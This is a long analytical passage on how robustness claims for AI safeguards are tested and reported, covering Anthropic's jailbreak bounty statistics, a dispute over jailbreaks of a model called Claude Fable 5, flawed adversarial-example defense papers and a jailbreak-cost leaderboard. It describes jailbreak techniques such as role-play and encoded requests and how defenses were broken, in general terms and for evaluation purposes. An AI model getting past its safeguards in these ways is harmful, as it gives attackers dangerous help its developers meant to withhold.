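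Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and change the approach for some questions. The other two had detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

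Anthropic reports 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. It counts only people who got past at least one question. In all, 13,960 users tried the demo, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. One participant found the universal jailbreak, which is one in 339 by Anthropic's count, or one in about 14,000 if everyone who tried the demo is included.

It is still true that 183 people failed against the prototype, but many readers will have predicted from that result that the public would fail too, and the demo refuted that prediction.

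Anthropic pointed out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in practice it could watch for suspicious users and fix weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but they also partly apply to the original test, where participants learned which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once.

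### How much a result of zero can rule out

If each attacker succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* testers fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty accident:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 183 people, the test is good evidence that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people could find a universal jailbreak, but it can't show much more than that.

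For a public product, a success rate far below 1.6% still matters. If the true rate is 0.3%, a test with 183 people would find nothing 58% of the time. But among a thousand attackers, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. To bring the upper bound down to 0.3%, a company would need about a thousand testers, all of them unsuccessful.

The demo's rate of one in 339 is almost exactly 0.3%. A single success is too little to estimate a rate from, and Anthropic chose the 339 by how well they did. Still, the demo and the earlier test are compatible even if nothing went wrong with the classifiers in between.

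The bound depends on what is counted. Using all 405 people invited would halve it to about 0.7%, but most of them hardly tried. If the total time spent was 3,000 hours, the bound is one success per thousand hours. Hours are also a poor unit, because a hundred people who spend an hour each may all try the same obvious things, while one person who spends a hundred hours can build on earlier failures.

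Later tests suggest that many participants in the first test may have stopped too early. The 183 active participants spent an average of 16 to 26 hours each, depending on which total is right. Cunningham and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks against a newer implementation of the same design, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours.

### Why later attackers may not resemble the testers

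The 1.6% figure applies only if later attackers are like the 183 participants. Anthropic selected them from 800 applicants, partly for their ethics. It paid them up to $15,000, which may be far less than a successful attack is worth to a criminal group or a government. They were also limited to the techniques and tools available at the time.

Real attackers don't work independently. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, people who could never have found it can copy it. The share of people able to discover one is then a poor estimate of the share able to use one, at least until the company fixes the weakness.

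The difference can also favour the defender. Most chatbot users aren't trying to attack it, and many of those who are have less skill than the people Anthropic recruited. A real attacker also gets no scores from a grader and may lose their account. So 1.6% could be too high for ordinary attackers, but it is not an upper limit for a determined group.

The best evidence comes from the follow-up work, in which Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems, each with eight questions and a bounty of at least $25,000. They counted a "high-risk" vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and a universal jailbreak only if the attack got answers to all eight.

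| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Newest system | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The third row matters most. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find some, with "substantial effort and automated tools". An upper bound calculated from the bounty would have been wrong for those experts, even though they attacked the same system.

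The newest system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the strongest result of the four. It may be, but the numbers are small. The previous generation had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, a system no better than the old one would have about 1.1 on average in 198,000 queries, and none about a third of the time. The fall in high-risk vulnerabilities from 13 to 1 is somewhat better evidence, though if the two systems were equally weak, a gap at least that favourable to the new one would still appear roughly 15% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

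British and American government testers also found universal jailbreaks in versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and Anthropic changed the design in response. The UK government reports that every system its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested is vulnerable to some form of bypass, though universal jailbreaks now take longer to find. The longer search time is the better argument for the classifiers. They have made universal jailbreaks harder to find, which is a real achievement, but they have not made them impossible.

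### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model it considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. Anthropic gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model, and pass them to a weaker model.

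In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. Outside testing organisations had also found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far" (long jobs the model carries out by itself), though the same sentence added that AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first test. The company said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

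Finding no universal jailbreak in a thousand hours is compatible with a rate of one for every 333 hours of similar work. A team of ten could put in 333 hours in a week. The announcement doesn't include the number of participants or the pass mark, so readers can't work out a rate per person as they can for the 2025 test.

The announcement also opens by calling Fable 5 a model "we've made safe for general use", and later describes the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Both phrases are judgements about acceptable risk, but neither specifies the risk the company accepted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quoted the second phrase and repeated the 1,000-hour figure. SecurityWeek's launch story said outside testers had failed to find "critical bypasses", a broader claim than finding no universal jailbreak on long tasks.

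Shortly after Fable 5 launched, an online jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A spokesperson argued that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company found that some of the output had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public.

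Pliny and Anthropic were using "jailbreak" to mean different things. By the ordinary definition, Pliny may have had one. Anthropic denied a narrower claim, that anyone had beaten the classifiers and obtained dangerous help. Its finding about where the output came from rests on its own examination.

### How the model went offline

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards in the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were also a concern.

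At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

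On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Fortune (2026) also mentions concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan describe months of conflict between the administration and Anthropic over military contracts, and cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. Given these other possible motives, the shutdown is not a clean test of how officials read a safety claim.

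### Three readings of the same finding

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's reasoning in a post reproduced in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026). He wrote that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's abilities get them. He said that Anthropic had to repair any vulnerability, "big or small", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix this one or to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the problem as isolated. Officials did not see an equal threat from other companies' models, which they considered less capable than Mythos.

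Anthropic replied the same day the order was issued with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It described the finding as a "narrow potential jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and argued that recalling models over such a finding would stop every company from releasing new ones.

Many security specialists agreed that the response was excessive. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the model had done the kind of work defenders need from it, and that the government's reaction was "way out of line" with the research. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* supported an open letter asking the government to reconsider. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) criticized both sides, arguing that the ban could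 at best delay the problem because other models would soon catch up, but also that there is "no foolproof way" to stop people using AI for harm.

When the model returned, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a method of bypassing the safeguards, no longer a "potential" one. It also disclosed that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the 12 June statement had not mentioned. But it reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. A new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work.

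Much of this rests on Anthropic's account alone. The company ran the tests on other models, measured the 99% and judged the finding minor. It also relayed the opinion of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Moussouris's view independently supports the claim that the work was routine, though Anthropic chose Moussouris as the reader. Amazon has declined to discuss the details. Android Authority nevertheless presented the comparison with other models as the result of "closer inspection", without making clear who had done the inspecting.

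Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't fully answer Sacks, because it shows only that the flaws Amazon found were easy ones. The government worried that the same technique might work on hard ones, where Fable 5 could do what weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, and if outside testers confirmed that, the government's case would be much weaker. If the technique did work on harder targets, calling it "narrow" would offer little reassurance.

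### Whether the claim was misread

Amazon's finding did not refute the launch claim. A technique that unlocks one kind of task isn't universal, so an official who thought it proved Anthropic wrong would have been reading the claim outside its scope. There are some signs of this misreading. Sacks complained that Anthropic had "championed the guardrails", and the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) referred simply to "the jailbreak", as if there were only one kind. Herrera and Nolan also cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which Anthropic had said on launch day were probably impossible.

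Sacks argued that any failure of the guardrails was serious because of what Mythos could do without them. He never wrote that Anthropic had promised to stop every jailbreak, so his argument doesn't depend on misreading the company's claim. An official with his worry wants to know how much of Mythos's ability the worst known bypass can release, and a claim about universal jailbreaks doesn't measure that.

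The universal jailbreak is a better measure of risk for weapons than for hacking. Sharma and colleagues designed it around an amateur who needs many correct answers in a row and can't check them. A hacker may need only one working exploit and can test it by running it. A broad jailbreak is still useful to hackers, since a large cyberattack has many stages, but a narrow one could do far more damage in hacking than in a chemistry project. Anthropic carried over both the measure and the reassurance it offers from weapons to hacking.

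Anthropic also broadened the claim when repeating it. At the launch, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later, Anthropic wrote that "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak", leaving out both the restriction to long tasks and AISI's progress. The new sentence may still have been true, and the statement did warn that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But an official deciding that evening how far to trust the safeguards would have wanted to know that a government laboratory had already made progress towards one.

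I therefore put more of the blame on the claim than on its readers.

The launch announcement used the term "universal jailbreak" without defining it in the main text and gave no measure of what a narrower jailbreak could do. On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic published its fullest explanation of minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks and a proposed scale for rating their severity.

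## What reviewers are asked to check, and what gets past them

Anthropic announced its test results for Fable 5 without outside review. When researchers submit a defense to a conference, though, a few volunteers, mostly fellow researchers, read the paper and recommend whether to accept it. ICML aims for three reviews per paper, and in 2026 its reviewers had four weeks to write them. Reviewers have little control over how others later retell a claim, but they can ask authors to state its scope and can often spot a faulty test from the paper alone.

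### Checks with a known answer

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance for both authors and reviewers. They included a checklist for authors to state a precise threat model, test the defense against adaptive attacks, justify any limit on the size of an attacker's changes to an input, release the code and trained model, and report accuracy without an attack.

Many of the other items check the evaluation itself. The most useful have a correct result known in advance, so a wrong result means the attack or the code is faulty, however good the defense is.

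One check is to raise the perturbation budget until the defense has to fail. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any picture with any other, so an attack that still fails at that budget isn't working. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to plot accuracy against increasing budgets until accuracy reaches zero. A reviewer can check the plot without running any code or understanding the defense.

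Another check is to double the number of steps the attack takes. If the longer attack fools the model more often, the shorter one stopped too early and the reported accuracy is too high. A hundred to a thousand steps are usually enough for small colour photographs, though attacks on some defenses have needed a million. Attackers' limited resources don't justify testing with a short attack, because hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

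Testers can also remove a defense's protective parts and run the same attack on the network that remains. Ordinary networks are easy to fool, so if the attack fails there too, something other than the defense is stopping it. If a defense relies on randomness, testers can fix the random choice, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually bring the randomness back.

These checks can expose a bad test, but passing them doesn't prove that a test is good. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item on the list, and that some of the strongest defenses, including the one by Madry and colleagues, don't satisfy all of them. The first item is a warning against following the list mindlessly.

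### An accuracy that no defense could reach

In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted a paper that fails the first of these checks. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposes a defense that filters and reconstructs an image before classifying it. According to Carlini, a graph in the paper shows more than 60% accuracy on MNIST digits when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5.

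No defense can do that. No pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every digit into the same plain grey square, and the model then has no way to tell which digit was there. If it always answers "3", it is right only when the original was a 3, about one time in ten, and random guessing does no better. (Ones are slightly more common in the standard test set, so always answering "1" would score about 11%.)

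This limit applies to every model and training method. A result of 60% means the test missed an attack that requires no knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues had used the same grey picture as an example in their 2019 guidance.

A second warning sign was that the paper reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). Diallo and Patras explained that their defense removes noise from the images, which makes them easier to classify. But an attacker can always leave the images unchanged, which would have kept accuracy at 83%, so the attack in the paper was weaker than no attack.

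Carlini found similar errors in a defense that the same conference had accepted a year earlier. That paper reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. It also reported that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the image could not fool the classifier, although almost every MNIST digit lies entirely within that area.

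### Three breaks, one line each

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traces the Sabre defense's high accuracy under attack to a bug in the evaluation code. Testers sometimes replace part of a defense with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding. Sabre's code used such a substitute where it didn't belong, so the attack followed the wrong gradients. Carlini removed the substitute by editing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

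Diallo and Patras replied that their released code was incomplete, and they published a new version. It also rounded the pixel values, a step the paper had not described. This step did need a smooth substitute, which the code lacked. Carlini added one, again by editing one line, and the defense failed again.

Diallo and Patras said they had left the step out of the paper because space was short and it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini answered that if the defense fails without the step, the paper should have described it. Carlini's argument is stronger, because anyone who built Sabre from the published description would have had a defense with no robust accuracy.

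Diallo and Patras then said that the fix needed a further adjustment for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks to ask what the adjustment was, then asked the conference's program chairs for help, but learned nothing more. Carlini published the story on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. The new code arrived at the end of the month with changes to about 300 lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

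This account of the correspondence is Carlini's. The first two breaks are easier to verify, because Carlini printed the edited lines.

Carlini concludes that the reviewers were either unable to do the work properly or too overworked to do it. A reviewer who received a proof that P = NP, a famous open question in computer science, would be suspicious and call in an expert. Reviewers of defenses against adversarial examples often do neither, perhaps because they don't realise how hard the problem is. Carlini acknowledges that reviewers are unpaid and that several respected colleagues advised against publishing the complaint.

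Two papers in two years are too few to show how often such errors get through, especially since Carlini looks for broken defenses. But a reviewer could have caught both errors by looking at a graph, so errors that are visible only in the code probably get through more easily.

### A checklist filled in without being answered

Conferences could require authors to complete a checklist, but authors can do so without giving the information it is meant to collect. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) propose training one network to attack images while another learns to classify them correctly. They first posted the paper in 2018, before Carlini and colleagues published their guidance. The 2020 version has an appendix that says the evaluation is trustworthy because the team verified "all items" on the checklist in that guidance.

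The item "State a precise threat model" requires a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Jiang and colleagues describe only their defense, answering that they have no attack detector or denoiser, that they don't obscure gradients, and that their model is not aware of the attack mechanism. The last point is also backwards, since the item requires stating what the attacker knows about the model.

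The body of the paper supplies most of what the checklist entry leaves out. It limits the defense to max-norm attacks, gives the attacker access to all the model's parameters in the main tests, and sets the budget at 0.031 per pixel. Its formulas imply that any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. It lacks only a justification for the budget. The claim therefore has a clear scope, but a reviewer who relied on the checklist would not find it.

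Other entries in the appendix are more informative. The team raised the budget until accuracy reached zero. It also tried 100,000 random changes to each image, which fooled the model far less often than the gradient attack did. But the team skipped the item on releasing code and models, and wrote in a note on the first page that the code will follow once the paper is accepted.

The entry on attack length matters more. It cites a graph showing that the attack eventually stops improving, but the paper's most impressive result comes from a different set of experiments. There, a model keeps 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tried, while Madry and colleagues' method keeps about 47% at the same budget. In the same experiments, the baseline model's accuracy ranged from 62% to 75% depending on the attack. A spread that wide suggests that a better attack might lower the figures further,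 so a reviewer should have asked for the same graph for these experiments.

### What the conferences ask now

The major conferences differ in what they ask authors and reviewers about the scope of a claim.

| Conference | What it asks | Threat model |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors state whether the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope | No general requirement |
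| ICML 2026 | Reviewers rate whether the evidence supports the central claims, and comment on limitations | No general requirement |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Machine-learning papers describe the attackers, the parts of the system exposed to them, and how general and practical the attack is | Required |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | The committee publishes its reasons for accepting each paper, and its concerns | Not mentioned in the call for papers |

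NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* comes closest to addressing claims that leave out their limits. It says that claims should match the results in "how much the results can be expected to generalize". A strict reviewer could have used this wording to object to the Spotlighting abstract, which left out that the team had tested only one simple attack. But NeurIPS also reminds reviewers that answering "no" to some of the checklist's questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. This leniency gives authors less reason to hide limits, but it also means that an overstated abstract may go unpenalized.

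ICML's 2025 review form had a separate heading for claims and evidence. On the 2026 form, ICML covers them under a general soundness rating and, like NeurIPS, tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations.

USENIX has the most specific rule, the only one of the four that would require a defense paper to state who the attacker is. USENIX also sets a deadline for code and other supporting material three days after the paper is due, whereas IEEE S&P encourages but doesn't require sharing such material for accepted papers. Access to the code matters as much as the wording of the claim, because Sabre's bug was in its code.

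Neither ICML nor IEEE S&P requires reviewers to read appendices. If a paper states the limits of its threat model only in an appendix, reviewers may miss them, as may later readers.

The public statement at IEEE S&P has an advantage over the other measures because it puts the committee's doubts in the published PDF, where later readers can see them. Authors may add a reply of up to 500 words, or revise the paper until the conference agrees to remove a concern. But the statement can't cover problems that reviewers missed, such as an impossible result.

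Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules changes what authors claim. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, so a researcher could compare defense abstracts from before and after and count how many specify the attacker and the budget. The indirect evidence is mixed. The papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 generally included adaptive attacks, though weak ones, while the survey of backdoor defenses found almost no adaptive attacks. Guidance seems able to make a test common in some areas, but not to ensure that authors do it well.

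### A conference track for refutations

Conferences could make it easier to correct errors that reviewers miss in the few weeks they have. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate section of each major conference for papers that challenge earlier ones. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, constructive and about something important, and the conference would link it to the paper it criticises. The original authors would take part in the review.

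Journals can publish corrections and force a retraction, but the largest machine-learning conferences generally leave both to the authors. Critics can write a blog post, as Carlini did, but no independent expert checks it and many readers of the original paper never see it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a well-known paper on adversarial examples whose published critique has 2% as many citations. They also argue that reviewers at the main conference are often indifferent to the work being criticized and, less commonly, have ties to it.

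The proposed track would accept refutations of false results and critiques of papers that draw too broad a conclusion from correct results. Both errors affect robustness claims. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of "model collapse", the prediction that AI models will deteriorate as they train on text and images made by earlier models. The original experiments trained each new model only on the output of the one before. When other researchers mixed in real data, they found little or no deterioration. Several of the track's proposers wrote those later papers, so they have an interest in making critiques easier to publish.

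A paper can be refuted only if it makes a definite claim. In 2020 Carlini complained that the paper on InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private, called the method private without defining the word. Without a definition, no attack could count as a break. A track that accepted only refutations would leave such a paper unchallenged, which is one reason Schaeffer and colleagues want the track to include critiques too.

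The first of three objections is that good refutations already get into the main conferences, and in security this is partly true. Athalye et al. and Nasr et al. both published attacks on large groups of defenses at major venues. But a one-line fix to a single paper is harder to publish as original research. Carlini described the first attack on Sabre as "entirely uninteresting", though it was still important to anyone thinking of using the defense.

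The second objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile papers. Schaeffer and colleagues rely on the review criteria and replies from the original authors to prevent this. That might work, but it would take more of the reviewers' time. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves complain of a shortage of qualified reviewers.

The third objection is that refutations can be wrong too. A team claimed that a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Reviewers of an attack paper should therefore ask for the code and run the same kind of checks.

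No major conference appears to have adopted the proposal. The nearest equivalent is the NeurIPS category for negative results, which in 2026 required such results to be surprising and to change how researchers approach an important question. The attack on Sabre would probably not have qualified, because few specialists would be surprised that another defense had failed. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites attempts to reproduce earlier work, but a correct critique of a conclusion that is too broad may not reproduce anything.

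### Whether reviewers ask too much of defenses

Eykholt and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint to Carlini's. They argue that so many defenses have failed that reviewers now expect a new one to be "almost perfect", able to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Reviewers often suspect, even without evidence, that the authors haven't tested enough, and the authors have too little time to run more experiments before the decision. This gives researchers less reason to work on defenses. Eykholt and colleagues also think reviewers are easier on attack papers, even those that assume access no real attacker would have.

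Both complaints can be true. The checks in the 2019 guidance don't require a defense to be strong. A defense that keeps 20% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 and falls to 10% at 0.5 could pass them all, and a modest claim about it would be true. Carlini doesn't demand perfection either, and accepts that most defenses eventually get broken.

The two problems may have a common cause. A faulty attack makes a defense look stronger than it is, so reviewers who are impressed only by near-perfect results will tend to reject papers with honest tests and accept papers with faulty ones.

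It is hard to know how many useful defenses reviewers have rejected, because rejected papers and their reviews usually stay private, and Eykholt and colleagues give no count. ICML now publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and those of rejected papers if the authors agree, so researchers could begin to check whether reviewers reject defenses for specific flaws or out of general suspicion.

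## Proposals for wording, testing and updating robustness claims

Reviewers can make authors state a threat model, but they can't make anyone else read it. An author might answer that this is the reader's problem: someone who has described the attacker, the budget and the test has told the truth, and owes nothing more to people who skip that part. The argument depends on three premises:

1. Readers can find the limits of a claim.
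2. They can understand those limits.
3. People who repeat the claim will repeat its limits.

### What authors owe their readers

The first premise is true of a specialist who has the whole paper and time to read it, but only if the paper states its limits. Libon and colleagues list six evaluations of distillation defenses that allowed only one query per question without stating that limit. One of them warned that stronger attackers might do better but didn't describe those attackers.

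Readers need to know whether a limit matters for their own system. For example, a manager whose service lets users write the opening words of a reply would have to realise that this feature can undo a defense against copying. Libon and colleagues argue that a company that misses this is worse off than one with no defense, because it believes it is safe and stops looking for something better. This is plausible, but they have no evidence of how companies behave.

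The third premise is the weakest. Greenberg's citation study and the tests of chatbot summaries both found that limits disappear when claims are retold, and this can happen in a single retelling. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals, described Anthropic's 99% figure for its new Fable 5 classifier as "independently verified" by CAISI. Anthropic had reported only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought highly of them.

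Holding the author responsible when these premises fail requires a further premise, that someone who can easily prevent a predictable misunderstanding should do so. This seems right, and it also limits the duty. Authors can easily add a few words such as "on one simple kind of attack" to their titles, abstracts and announcements, but they don't control how a reporter interprets a clear abstract. A company that sells the defense has a greater duty than an academic author, because it writes the product page and profits when customers take its claims to be stronger than they are.

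The abstract needs to state only the one or two limits most likely to change a reader's decision. The rest of the threat model can stay in the body of the paper, because an abstract full of conditions would be unreadable.

### Claiming less

Qi and colleagues, who compared defenses to safes rated for fifteen minutes, want authors to make narrow claims and test them well. Under this proposal, researchers who call a model "tamper-resistant" would have to state how many fine-tuning steps it resists and on what kinds of data. Reviewers could compare that claim with the experiments, and anyone with the weights could try to refute it.

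An author could game the rule by narrowing the claim until no real attacker fits it, while keeping a broad title. To prevent this, reviewers could ask who is likely to attack within the stated limits, and what the result should not be used for. MLCommons, an industry group, states what an early version of its jailbreak benchmark should not be used for. Besides listing the usual restrictions, such as English-only tests and single-turn conversations, it warns that the benchmark's automatic judge makes too many errors for "high-stakes decisions". A buyer can act on that warning without knowing anything about automatic judges. But the benchmark's published results are anonymous, so nobody can use them to check a particular company's claim.

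A claimant can also narrow a definition after seeing the results. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start, and to score the user's request separately from the model's reply, since the two together show how serious a finding is. Anthropic and Pliny had no shared definition of "jailbreak" in June, so they were arguing about different things.

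### Reporting more than one result

Libon and colleagues propose that a paper whose main contribution is a defense should report results under several threat models. In their case study, a larger query budget was enough to remove most of the apparent protection. An author who had to publish the results for both the smaller and larger budgets couldn't present either as a fixed property of the defense.

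Nobody can test every combination of interface features and query budget. Six features that a company can switch on or off and five budgets already give 320 combinations, and each would need its own study.

Authors have to choose which attackers to test, and they could choose five weak ones that differ only slightly. They could also report an average, as the TAR paper did with its 28 attacks. It would be better to keep strengthening the attacker until the defense fails, and to report the point of failure along with the other results. Reviewers can check for that point on a graph. If the defense never fails, the authors should state where they stopped. A series of results won't fit in an abstract, so the abstract should give the result for the strongest attacker that the defense's users are likely to face.

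### Putting a price on an attack

If every system can be broken, readers learn little from a report that one was. The summary of a talk by Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives attacks a 100% success rate across the leading models tested, but adds that developers' work has made them much harder to carry out. A robustness claim can express that difference by stating how much effort an attack takes.

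FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published such costs in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team tested models from four companies on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public papers, code and forums. Some give the model a fictional role, and others encode the request. The team combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand.

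An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of the five subjects. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. They tried the attacks that worked on at least half of these on 24 more, and ran only those that passed both rounds on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
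|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. Knowing about it also helps anyone choosing between them, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

### What it means that two models held

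FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held against every attack we ran". More exactly, none of 1,500 fixed attacks reached the 75% mark in any subject, in ordinary chat, in the week of 13 July 2026. An attack that worked on 50 of the 72 requests would not have counted. The team also left out methods that adjust an attack after seeing the model's replies. Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

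The announcement warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety". Five days later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and also co-wrote the leaderboard report. The jailbreak is compatible with what the announcement said, but anyone who had shortened the announcement to "GPT-5.6 Sol can't be jailbroken" was wrong.

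The $14,000 comes from the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound on Anthropic's 183 testers. Timm and colleagues converted the highest plausible rate of working attacks into the lowest plausible average cost of finding one. The report gives the same figure, $14,200, for all four models in biology, where random search found no working attacks, so the number reflects the size of the test more than the strength of a particular model. It is also an average, so if working attacks occurred at the highest plausible rate, someone who spent a tenth of the money would still have about a 10% chance of finding one.

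Errors by the automatic grader also make "no universal jailbreak in biology" a weaker claim than it sounds. People checked 600 of the grader's verdicts and found that it had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with about 48, fewer than the 54 it needs to count as universal. The grader may do better on the thorough answers that a strong jailbreak produces, and it did detect ten universal biology jailbreaks against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues are probably right that these errors don't affect the ranking of the models.

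### How a price can mislead

A dollar price is easy to repeat without its conditions, as FAR.AI did in its own announcement. The announcement states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". In the full report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one subject, and no attack was universal in biology. The announcement also refers to "identical conditions". The attacks were the same, but the team tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models and used different reasoning settings and reply length limits. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 63 to 0.

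The price also depends on how the testers calculate it. They got $58 by dividing what they had spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. An appendix instead estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. The announcement gives $24 for hacking, which it calls Grok's weakest subject. The appendix's method gives $206, which makes hacking the most expensive of the four subjects in which Grok failed. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screening would pay $954. The ranking of the companies is the same under each calculation, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any of the prices.

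A developer could raise the estimated dollar cost of an attack without improving its safeguards. The estimate multiplies the number of attempts by what the developer charges for each one, so doubling its prices would double the apparent cost. Reporting the number of attempts as well would expose this. The estimate also applies only to the first attacker, since anyone who copies a published jailbreak pays almost nothing to find it.

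Outsiders can check only part of the work because FAR.AI removed details of the successful attacks from the public report. It offers the full version to governments, developers and established researchers. FAR.AI also tests models for many developers before release, so it has working relationships in the industry it ranks.

### A standard that only failure can settle

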